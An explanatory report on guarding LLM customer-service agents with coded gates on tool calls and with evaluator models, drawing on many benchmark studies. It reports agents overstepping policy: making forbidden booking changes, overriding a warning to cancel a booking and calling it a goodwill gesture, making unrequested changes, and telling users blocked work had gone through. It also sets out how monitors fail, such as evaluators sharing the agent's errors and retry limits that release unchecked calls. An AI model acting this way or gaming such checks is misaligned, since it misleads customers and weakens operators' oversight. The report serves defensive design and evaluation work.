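Stronger models make silent errors too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples from airline tasks in the benchmark's first version. An agent using GPT-5 recorded an extra bag as free when the customer should have paid $50. Another, using Claude Opus 4.1, charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A gate that checked the baggage allowance could have stopped the first error. Catching the second requires information about what the customer asked for, which the database doesn't record.

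### Four gates on fifty airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024. They ran each task five times, using a corrected set of 50 airline tasks. In the first version of the set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults such as wrong answer keys, according to *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton's agent leaderboard. A wrong key could cause a correct block to be scored as a failure.

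Without gates, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs, or 29.6%. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool returning an error. With four gates, the agent succeeded in 105 runs, or 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The team then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points.

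With gates, the agent was also more consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 26.0% of tasks, compared with 8.0% without them. Consistency matters to an operator because a customer's request usually gets only one run.

A gate can change the outcome only if it blocks something, so the team split the tasks by whether any gate had done so. On the 26 tasks where one had, success rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the total:

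(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

The gates can't have caused the rise on tasks where they blocked nothing. That rise probably reflects chance differences between runs, and its confidence interval includes zero. A fairer estimate of the gates' effect is therefore about 10 points.

Even on the 26 tasks where a gate stepped in, the agent failed two runs in three. The 78% figure implies about 137 silent failures in the original 250 runs, and the 31 extra successes equal less than a quarter of that number. Many silent failures must have had causes that these four rules didn't cover.

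The team also tested the same gates with GPT-5.2, again with five runs per task but without a replication. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. But the pattern was similar. Success doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a gate blocked a call, and fell slightly on the others. The gates still blocked calls from this stronger model in 43 of 250 runs. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and newer ones may break these rules less often.

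Zhang and colleagues provide independent support. They had a language model turn the airline policy into 16 rules and placed a gate in front of the tools to enforce them. With Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the success rate rose from 39% to 54%. The share of runs in which the agent made a change that wasn't in the reference solution fell from 54% to 35%.

### Good gates and bad ones

Reddy and colleagues checked each gate's blocks against the reference solutions, counting a block as right if the solution didn't make the blocked call. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic economy, which the team tested but left out of the main four. The last column shows how success changed when the team removed one gate from the set of five.

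| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Right | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | Mispricing free bags or removing bags | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | Forbidden changes to basic economy bookings | 18 | 15 | +6 |
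| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The cancellation gate was never wrong, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Both always give the same verdict on the same facts, so a badly written rule produces the same mistake every time. Stopping a forbidden change also doesn't necessarily help the agent finish the task. The passenger gate made no mistakes, but success was higher without it.

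The team concludes that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. The audit supports this, but the removal test adds little evidence because removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points. The paper gives no margin of error, and success on tasks without any blocks changed by 5 points in the main test. The team also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so new tasks might expose faults that the audit missed.

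Rules that a model writes need the same scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues' 16 rules blocked none of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. When the team had the model translate the policy again in an earlier version of the rule format, the new rules wrongly blocked 10 of the 49. Most of these blocks came from a stricter reading of the basic economy rules. Replaying known good transactions through a gate before switching it on would catch this kind of error.

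Too much blocking can cancel out the benefit of guards. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a system that generates Python guards from a written policy, and measured the share of airline tasks that an agent completed in all four of its runs. With ToolGuard, this share rose from 46% to 52% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The guards blocked more than 70% of the changes that each agent proposed. On tasks that required changing a booking, Sonnet's share fell from 50% to 19%. Kang and colleagues were comparing ToolGuard with their own model-based checker, so they had an interest in the result, but the losses are measured against agents with no guard.

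### When there is little to catch

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse most forbidden changes. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 without the gates to 37 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. A second gate, tested on BFCL, a general test of tool use, had nothing to block in 200 cases. When the tools already enforce the rules, a gate duplicates an existing check and adds another place for bugs. A developer who controls the tool can get the same protection by putting the rule inside it.

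Some agents rarely break rules of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%. Without the gate, this agent had made a forbidden change in only 7 of 200 runs. Its usual mistakes were choosing the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details in a call that the policy allowed. On the benchmark's telecom tasks, Qwen3-235B made changes that the policy allowed but nobody had asked for, often by turning on roaming. Changes that weren't part of the reference solution occurred in 54% of its runs.

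The measured benefit depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks picked because they provoked forbidden changes, Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12.4. A developer can estimate the benefit beforehand by running the gates over recorded conversations and counting how often they would have blocked an action.

### What the agent does after a rejection

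A gate can stop a call, but the agent still has to find an acceptable plan. With Reddy and colleagues' gates in place, the agent failed all five runs of one airline task because it kept triggering the same rejection and never found one.

*LEANGUARD* includes a test of whether it helps to tell the agent why a call was blocked. The test ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer service tasks under three conditions: no guard, a guard that reported only that a call had not run, and a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

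| | No guard | Rejection only | Rejection with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions that later met the rules and ran | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When a rejection included a reason, the agents repeated fewer blocked calls and corrected more of them, though corrections remained rare. Some blocked actions had no acceptable version, so the agent was right to drop them. The difference in completed tasks between rejections with and without a reason could be due to chance.

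Unlike Reddy and colleagues' gates, this guard didn't raise the success rate, and the rate clearly fell when the guard gave bare rejections. One likely reason is that agents without a guard made forbidden changes in only 28 of 1,390 runs, so there was little damage to prevent. The guard stopped far more than 28 calls, which gave it many chances to interrupt work that would have ended well.

Software can sometimes correct a blocked call. *LEANGUARD* searched for a small edit that would make the call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one for 88 of the 252 rejections caused by a wrong argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. It ran this search on recorded conversations, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have done better with the corrections.

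A gate can protect the records and still leave the user with a false confirmation if it reports a refusal too late. In a separate test with simulated procurement projects, Zhang and colleagues' gate reported refusals to the agent only on the next turn, after the agent had already replied to the user. In 70 of 86 refusals, the reply from Qwen3.6-35B read as if the work had gone through. When the gate reported the refusal in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases.

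A developer might prefer a warning that the agent can override, in case the gate is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the airline tasks with Qwen3-235B. The gate blocked a call the first time, returning the rule and the reason, and let it through if the agent repeated it exactly. The agent received 30 warnings and repeated 9 of the calls, 8 of which broke the rules. Often the simulated customer had been pressing for an exception, and in one run the agent described a forbidden cancellation as a goodwill gesture.

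In another version, whenever the agent looked up or changed a booking, the software showed it the relevant facts and which rules applied, but did not block any action.

| | Success | Forbidden changes made in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate that blocks | 54% | 0 |

The last three success rates are too close to tell apart, so much of the gain in completed tasks may come from giving the agent better information at the right moment rather than from blocking its actions. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations their gates return to the agent may account for part of their result, and they didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. A hard block is worth having when even a few forbidden changes would do serious damage.

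### How many rules fit in code

The airline gates cover a handful of rules. To examine how far the approach extends, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University judged whether code could enforce each of the rules for agents in three benchmarks, in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. These were the τ²-bench airline tasks; CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars; and MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records. MedAgentBench had no rules for agents, so the team had language models write them.

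Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. These were 42 of the 51 airline rules, 17 of the 18 car rules and 34 of the 57 medical records rules. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. Most of these checks compare a call's arguments with stored records, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others enforce a fixed format for calls, have the software rather than the model ask for confirmation, or replace the model's wording with a fixed message. The other five rules, all medical, needed more complex methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

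Kang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the same airline. They found that 29 of 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results, so a guard that receives only the proposed call can't check them. The two teams divided the policy differently, but the main difference is in what information they give the guard. For example, a customer must confirm a booking before the agent makes it, but nothing in the call or the database shows whether the customer said yes. If the software displays a confirmation button and records the click, code can check for it. Hong and colleagues assumed that developers could redesign the system this way. They also added arguments to some tools, such as the customer's ID in a cancellation.

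The team then ran agents with and without the coded guards. The second column of the table shows the share of tasks in which an agent without guards broke at least one of the coded rules.

| Benchmark and model | Broke a coded rule, no guards | Success, no guards | Success, with guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
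| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The agents broke many rules even though the system prompt contained all of them. Success rose in all four comparisons, but with only 50 airline tasks, both airline gains could be chance. The medical gain depends on which unguarded agent is used for comparison. The one with the benchmark's original, more general tools succeeded in 64% of tasks, and the difference between that and the guarded agent's 67% could also be chance. The evidence that guards improve success is mixed, but they didn't reduce it in any of these tests.

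With the guards on, the violation rate in every row is zero by construction. The team counted violations in the unguarded runs using the same guards, set to record bad calls without blocking them. When blocking is turned on, the guards stop every call that would count as a violation.

This guarantee, which a model's judgement can't offer, covers only the rules as the developer encoded them. The medical guards enforced 23 of the 57 rules, partly because the team lacked the expertise to specify others, such as the right dosage units for each drug. If the developer translates a rule badly, a guard can score perfectly and still let through what the policy forbids. CAR-bench separately measures whether the agent followed the whole policy, based partly on a language model's judgement. On that measure, the share of tasks that complied rose from 83% to 97%.

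### Rules that code could not enforce

Hong and colleagues sorted the rules that code couldn't enforce into four kinds:

- Tone and manner, such as a medical assistant staying neutral.
- No invented information, such as the airline agent's duty to state only what the customer or its tools have provided.
- Order of procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
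- Common sense, such as offering compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it.

Code can enforce some rules about the order of an agent's actions. For example, a gate can require an agent to read a record before changing it, because the gate can check the log of earlier tool calls. Kang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 34% of the changes it made in tasks that called for a change. A benchmark that scores the final database can miss a skipped check. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that received full marks although the agent never checked the booking again after cancelling it. The order of questions in a conversation is harder to enforce, because code would first have to recognise what each question was about.

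Most wrong or off-topic text falls within these four kinds. Air Canada's chatbot gave invented information when it stated a refund policy that didn't exist, but it broke no rule about changing a booking. An airline agent that writes out a cake recipe doesn't call any tool, so a gate on its tools never runs. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent can also promise a refund without calling the tool that issues it. A fixed message can prevent errors in predictable texts, such as a cancellation notice, but it can't answer an unexpected question.

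*LEANGUARD* suggests that checks on tool calls are less effective when the harm is in the agent's reply, though it tested only deliberate attacks. Its checks cut the success rate of attacks made through the user's request from 57.9% to 5.9%. For attacks on customer service and travel agents where the reply itself was harmful, the rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

Hong and colleagues suggest making some of the vague rules exact. A developer could enforce the order of steps in a booking by splitting the work between two agents, so that the second can't start until the first has collected the customer's details. This rule is stricter than the original and requires a different design. A customer who opens with "two seats to Lisbon on Friday" would probably have to repeat the request to the second agent, unless the first passes it on.

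The example gate for compensation is weaker than the original rule, which was meant to stop the agent from offering compensation unprompted. The gate blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". Code can check that without judgement, but a customer who writes "my flight was six hours late, what do I get?" has asked clearly and is still blocked. The agent could tell the customer which word to type, but it could say the same to a customer who had never raised the subject. If that customer typed the word, the gate would allow the payment even though the agent had offered it unprompted.

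## How does an evaluator model check an agent's work before it takes effect?

An evaluator can apply rules that code can't, because it can interpret ordinary language. *PROBE* (2026), for example, describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 rules for its agent. Code checks 16 of them, and a language model helps to judge the other four, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a change and whether the agent disclosed internal prices.

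### Setting up an evaluator

The developer has to decide what the evaluator reads, which criteria it applies, what form its verdict takes, where to set the cut-off for blocking, and how many times the agent may try again.

PolicyGuard, the evaluator that Kang and colleagues built for the airline benchmark, runs whenever the agent proposes to change a booking. It reads the proposed call, the airline's policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far, including tool results. A version that did not receive the customer's and agent's messages approved no changes in 104 runs of tasks that required one, because it could not tell whether the customer had agreed to anything.

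An evaluator is better off not seeing the agent's own reasoning. Anthropic's agent platform includes a ready-made evaluator, called a grader. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the grader works in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. Kang and colleagues compared a separate evaluator with an agent that reviewed its own calls, using the same policy and checklist. Self-review raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four runs from 46% to 50%, while the separate evaluator raised it to 58%. The test had 50 tasks, so the separate evaluator's lead over self-review is only four tasks.

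Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends concrete criteria, such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values", because vague ones make the grader's verdicts inconsistent. Specific wording also improved results in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), where a model looked for unsupported statements in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the passages that the source didn't support. The model ranked a faulty answer as worse than a sound one 79% of the time when asked a general question, and 88% of the time when asked specifically about unsupported statements.

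A model can write the criteria, but someone should check them. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn the airline policy into checklists, then compared the two by hand. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklists covered 34 exactly and 8 partly, and left out 1. The checklists also listed a free baggage allowance as three bags when the policy allowed four. PolicyGuard therefore treats the full policy as authoritative and the checklist as a guide. When the team removed the policy text and made every checklist item binding, the evaluator blocked 60% of proposed changes, up from 44%.

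Criteria drawn from a policy don't cover what the customer wants. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a gate that combines coded checks with yes-or-no questions that a model answers. In a sample of 260 proposed database changes, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those violated none of the criteria in the questions.

PolicyGuard marks each checklist item MET or NOT MET, then gives a verdict of PASS or BLOCK. A block comes with one to three sentences telling the agent what is wrong and what to do next. The evaluator in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) is stricter and passes a tool's result only if it meets all four criteria, such as completing the task and respecting business rules. JevAct uses a decision model, which gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It counts an answer as "no" only if the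 probability of "yes" is 5% or less, so it blocks only when the model is confident.

The limit on retries also needs a rule for what happens when the agent reaches it. Anthropic's grader allows three rounds by default and 20 at most, then reports that the limit was reached. JevAct allows two revisions of a database change and then lets the next proposal through unchecked. The guards in GuardianAgentBench, the benchmark by Naik and colleagues, also allow two retries, but then block the call and alert a person. If an airline used JevAct's rule for refunds, an agent that kept proposing a refund would eventually get it through unchecked.

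### One answer, two drafts

Suppose the airline has cancelled a flight, and the customer asks whether they can have their money back and when it will arrive. The agent looks up the booking and the policy page on cancelled flights, then writes this draft:

> We cancelled your flight to Lisbon on Friday. You can have a full refund of $420 or change to another flight within 14 days for free. A refund will reach your card within five working days.

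The evaluator receives the question, the draft, both tool results and two criteria. The tool results must support every factual statement in the draft, and the draft must answer everything the customer asked. The evaluator lists the claims and looks for evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled Friday's flight to Lisbon | Booking record | Supported |
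| A full refund would be $420 | Booking record and policy page | Supported |
| The customer can change flights within 14 days for free | Policy page | Supported |
| The refund will arrive within five working days | None | Unsupported |

The evaluator returns the draft to the agent with a short criticism: "Neither source gives a time for refunds. Find one, or say that you don't know." The agent searches again and finds a payments page that gives a limit of ten working days for card refunds. It changes the last sentence to "A refund can take up to ten working days to reach your card." The evaluator then checks the whole draft again, because a revision can introduce new mistakes. Every claim now has support and the draft answers both questions, so it is sent.

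The developer set the stopping rule in advance. The program releases the first draft that meets both criteria and allows at most two revisions. If the third draft fails, the customer gets a fixed reply and a member of staff takes over. Here the loop stopped after one revision, having added one search, one draft and two evaluations.

The agent could have satisfied the first criterion by deleting the sentence about timing, but then the reply would have failed the second. Looking for evidence is often better than deleting. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested a rule that made the agent look up missing evidence before it gave a final answer. In 64 cases where the agent needed evidence, the rule added 21 look-ups. Ten of the 21 unsupported claims were wrong, and the agent corrected all ten. The other 11 were right by luck, so deleting them would have removed true statements. A single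 tool call could settle each question in these tests, which won't always be possible.

An evaluator can also have its own tools. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) describe a loop for research briefs in which the grader opens every web page the draft cites and checks every quotation.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The table of claims above is a small groundedness check. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built an automatic version:

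1. A program uses fixed rules to split the answer into single factual claims.
2. A search finds source text that shares each claim's most distinctive words.
3. A language model compares the claim with the whole source and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the source supports it.
4. The program flags the claim if its score is below 0.5.

The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers:

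P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75 and the claim passes.

Splitting text into separate claims is harder than it looks. One claim in the test combined the date of a woman's arrest with the 15-year prison term she could face. The source mentioned the prison term but not the date, and the claim scored 0.00. Deleting the claim would have removed the correct half too, but a rewriting model kept the prison term and removed the date.

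The team tried deletion and rewriting on 916 answers that a separate detector had flagged. Deletion left 64% of the text on average, and rewriting left 80%. Ratings from three judge models showed fewer faulty answers after either repair, but varied widely on how many remained. One model rated 65% of the rewritten answers faulty, and another rated 98% faulty. The system also edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had marked as clean, so automatic repair can damage good answers without anyone noticing.

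A developer also needs a rule for judging the whole answer from its claims. In *VAKRA* (2026), one unsupported claim makes the answer ungrounded, and a statement that the agent can't answer counts as grounded only if the document lacks the information. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a five-level scale from "ungrounded" to "fully grounded", and its prompt treats factual claims by an agent that called no tools as probably ungrounded. *VAKRA*'s strict rule suits refunds better because a mostly grounded reply can still contain one expensive false promise.

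### How accurate are the detectors?

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad answers a model catches and the share of good answers it passes. Guessing scores 50%. Three models each scored about 82.6% but made very different mistakes.

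The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 answers, 63 of them ungrounded. That proportion comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), in which an automatic audit labelled 6.3% of 19,390 agent replies in simulated business tasks as ungrounded. The ungrounded share ranged from 0.4% to 23.9% depending on the agent's model.

| Detector | Bad answers missed | Good answers blocked | Bad answers released per 1,000 | Good answers blocked per 1,000 |
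|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | about 4 | about 270 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | about 13 | about 135 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | about 20 | about 30 |

GPT-6 Sol would release the fewest bad answers, but more than four in five of its blocks would be wrong. In a loop, a false block causes an unnecessary revision, which may be acceptable. At an output gate that replaces blocked answers with an apology, false blocks would make the agent nearly useless for a quarter of its customers. The other two, which are decision models, took about 0.3 seconds per answer and cost less than 25 cents for the whole set, while GPT-6 Sol took 2 seconds per answer and cost about $11.

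A detector's accuracy also depends on the material it checks. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets. Qwen3-32B had an average balanced accuracy of 77.6%, and MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model built to check claims against documents, had 77.4%. Both scored about 60% on one of the datasets, ExpertQA, and close to 90% on another. An airline can therefore learn little from a published average about how a detector will do on its own refund pages.

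Long answers give a detector more chances to make a mistake. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10–14% of the sentences in news and other summaries, and the small Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. If a detector has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each sentence, it will judge every sentence in a five-sentence reply correctly 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

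Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the labels on 86–89% of summaries in two datasets. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 disputed summaries. Where the models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, they initially agreed with each other on only 83–88% of the disputes, so some of these cases have no obvious right answer.

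### Grounded but wrong

A groundedness check can't catch an error in the source. If the airline extends its refund time from ten working days to fifteen but forgets to update the payments page, the evaluator will still approve an answer of "ten working days", and a better detector would approve it with more confidence.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a strict comparison with a reference can also penalise an answer that adds something true. Asking judge models whether the answer was factually correct, rather than whether it was faithful to the reference, substantially reduced this bias for most of them. That may work for general knowledge, but a model can't know an airline's current refund rules from its training. Answers about those rules still have to be compared with a source, and the source has to be correct.

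Unsupported claims can help developers find gaps in an agent's sources. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support agent trained on human operators' past replies, some of which relied on information the agent couldn't access. Its developers checked each of the operators' claims against the knowledge base and customer records, and used the claims they could neither confirm nor refute to decide what to revise in the knowledge base and tools. If an airline's evaluator keeps rejecting statements about refund times, the page that should give those times may be missing.

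### Checking actions before they run

On the airline tasks, PolicyGuard raised the share that agents completed in all four runs by 12 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of the gain came from requests that the agent should refuse. With the evaluator, all three agents handled all 24 of these requests correctly in every run. On the 26 tasks that required a change, Sonnet completed two more than it did without the evaluator, and the other two agents showed no gain. On the benchmark's retail and telecom tasks, which the team ran only with GPT-5.4, the overall gain was about one percentage point.

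When an evaluator returns a call, the agent gets a second chance to think, which might help regardless of the verdict. *Think Before You Act* tests this with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, with one run per task. Sending back every proposed change once, without checking it, left success at 50%, while the full JevAct gate raised it to 72%. The gate's coded checks alone reached 68%, and the model's questions alone reached 57%. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending everything back worked as well as the full gate. The benefit of the verdicts themselves therefore depends on the agent, and for GPT-4.1 most of it came from the coded checks.

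Naik and colleagues' three guards in GuardianAgentBench also use a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before each tool call, it checks whether the arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is redundant or irrelevant. The guards' gains of 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) are relative to undefended agents, although the paper's introduction describes them as gains over a safety prompt. The prompt alone added 5.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score by 0.3. For these four models, the guards added 2.2 to 5.3 points more than the prompt did.

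The recovery rate of 19.9% and the false block rate of 0.5% come from one model, Claude Opus 4.5, in one agent framework. Without guards, the model failed 151 scenarios and passed 429. The guards turned 30 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, which raised overall success from 74.0% to 78.8% and left 121 of the original failures. Some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt without guards, but chance would also have turned some successes into failures, and only 2 successes became failures.

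Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and scored the results. People reviewed every scenario, but work that passes a guard may be more likely to pass a scorer based on the same model, even when both are wrong. The scorer agreed with human judgements on 56 of 60 cases, and its error rate of about 7% is larger than the 4.8-point gain. Errors that affect guarded and unguarded runs equally would largely cancel out, but 60 cases are too few to rule out errors that favour guarded runs.

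### Choosing a cut-off

As with a topic gate, moving an evaluator's cut-off to reduce misses increases false blocks, and vice versa. Mulakkayala and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake at seven cut-offs, using 6,921 claims from answers their detector had flagged. The table shows three of those cut-offs.

| Flag claims that score below | Unsupported claims missed (of 1,206) | Other claims flagged (of 5,715) |
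|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 254 (21%) | 1,098 (19%) |
| 0.50 | 171 (14%) | 1,549 (27%) |
| 0.90 | 108 (9%) | 2,217 (39%) |

Raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.50 catches 83 more unsupported claims and adds 451 false flags, or about 5 for each extra catch. Raising it again to 0.90 catches another 63 and adds 668 false flags, or about 11 for each extra catch. Of these three settings, 0.90 is therefore best only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad for the operator as a false flag, and 0.10 is best if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad.

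A false promise about a refund could cost the airline hundreds of dollars, while an extra revision could cost a few cents, so a strict cut-off makes sense. For a question about baggage sizes, the delay from a revision might matter more. No cut-off in the test caught every unsupported claim, because the model scored some of them above 0.90.

### Limiting misses when there is no score

Many evaluators return only "allow" or "block". The developer could try to calculate a score from the model's word probabilities, but Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. That leaves the evaluator's prompt as the main thing to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, developed a way to search for a prompt that keeps misses below a chosen limit. For a prompt p and a limit α,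 the problem is:

maximise U(p) subject to R(p) ≤ α

R(p) is the miss rate, or the share of bad items that the evaluator passes, and U(p) is the share of good items it passes. The developer can't observe the true miss rate on future traffic, but can calculate an upper bound from labelled examples. If an evaluator misses 5 of 100 bad examples, the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 9.1%, so the prompt meets a 10% limit. With 6 misses, the bound would be just over 10% and the prompt would fail.

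Testing many prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The team's simpler method, CPS, corrects for this by requiring higher confidence for each prompt. With 20 candidates, each has to meet the limit at 99.5% confidence, which allows only 2 misses in 100. In 4 of 12 tests on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the text, no candidate qualified.

CRISP, the second method, writes new prompts as it tests earlier ones. In each of up to 20 rounds, a model rewrites two prompts. It revises the qualifying prompt that passes the most good items to reduce false blocks, and the failing prompt with the fewest misses to catch more. The search could adapt to quirks of the examples used for certification, so the rewriting model is given only a separate training set, and a statistical procedure limits how much information the search can get from the certification examples.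 The search stops if it reaches that limit. When the search ends, CRISP chooses the qualifying prompt that passes the most good items.

It found a qualifying prompt in all 12 tests. The table shows its results on new examples from BIPIA, a prompt injection dataset, with GPT-5.4 mini as the evaluator.

| Limit on misses | Measured miss rate | Good items passed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, basic prompt | 38% | 93% |
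| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

Under the tightest limit, the evaluator blocked more than a fifth of the good items. It also missed far fewer bad items than the limit allowed, which suggests that the search settled on an overcautious prompt. The other tests covered direct attacks, leaked system prompts and disclosures of private information, so the method's performance on off-topic requests and unsupported answers is unknown. In principle, the method needs only labelled examples of good and bad items.

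The bound assumes that future items come from the same mix as the labelled examples, and that the evaluator's model doesn't change and always gives the same verdict on the same item. It doesn't cover users who keep adapting their messages until one gets through. Even when the assumptions hold, the team's settings allow up to a 10% chance that the chosen prompt exceeds the limit. A new refund policy, a different kind of customer or a model update can invalidate the result, and the airline would then have to label new examples and run the search again.

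The limit also caps the share of bad items that get through, not their number. If the airline's agent starts making twice as many mistakes of the same kinds, twice as many will reach customers even though the miss rate stays within its limit.

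## Why do evaluators approve wrong answers?

An evaluator and the agent it checks are usually both language models trained on much the same text. Suppose the airline's agent tells a customer that any ticket can be changed for free within 24 hours, because many other airlines allow it. An evaluator that hasn't seen the fare rules may pass the claim for the same reason. Evaluators also pass wrong answers when they can't work out the right one, when the fault is deep in a long record, when the text reads well, or when no criterion covers the fault.

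### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

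The team then used the strongest model from each company as a judge, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models from their own company more than other models.

Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

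k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If an agent and an evaluator are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The evaluator is then wrong on 55% of the questions the agent gets wrong, compared with 10% of all questions.

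Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its first choice. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

The team had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without showing them the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

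Better models may not stop evaluators from approving wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their data.

### Does a different model family help?

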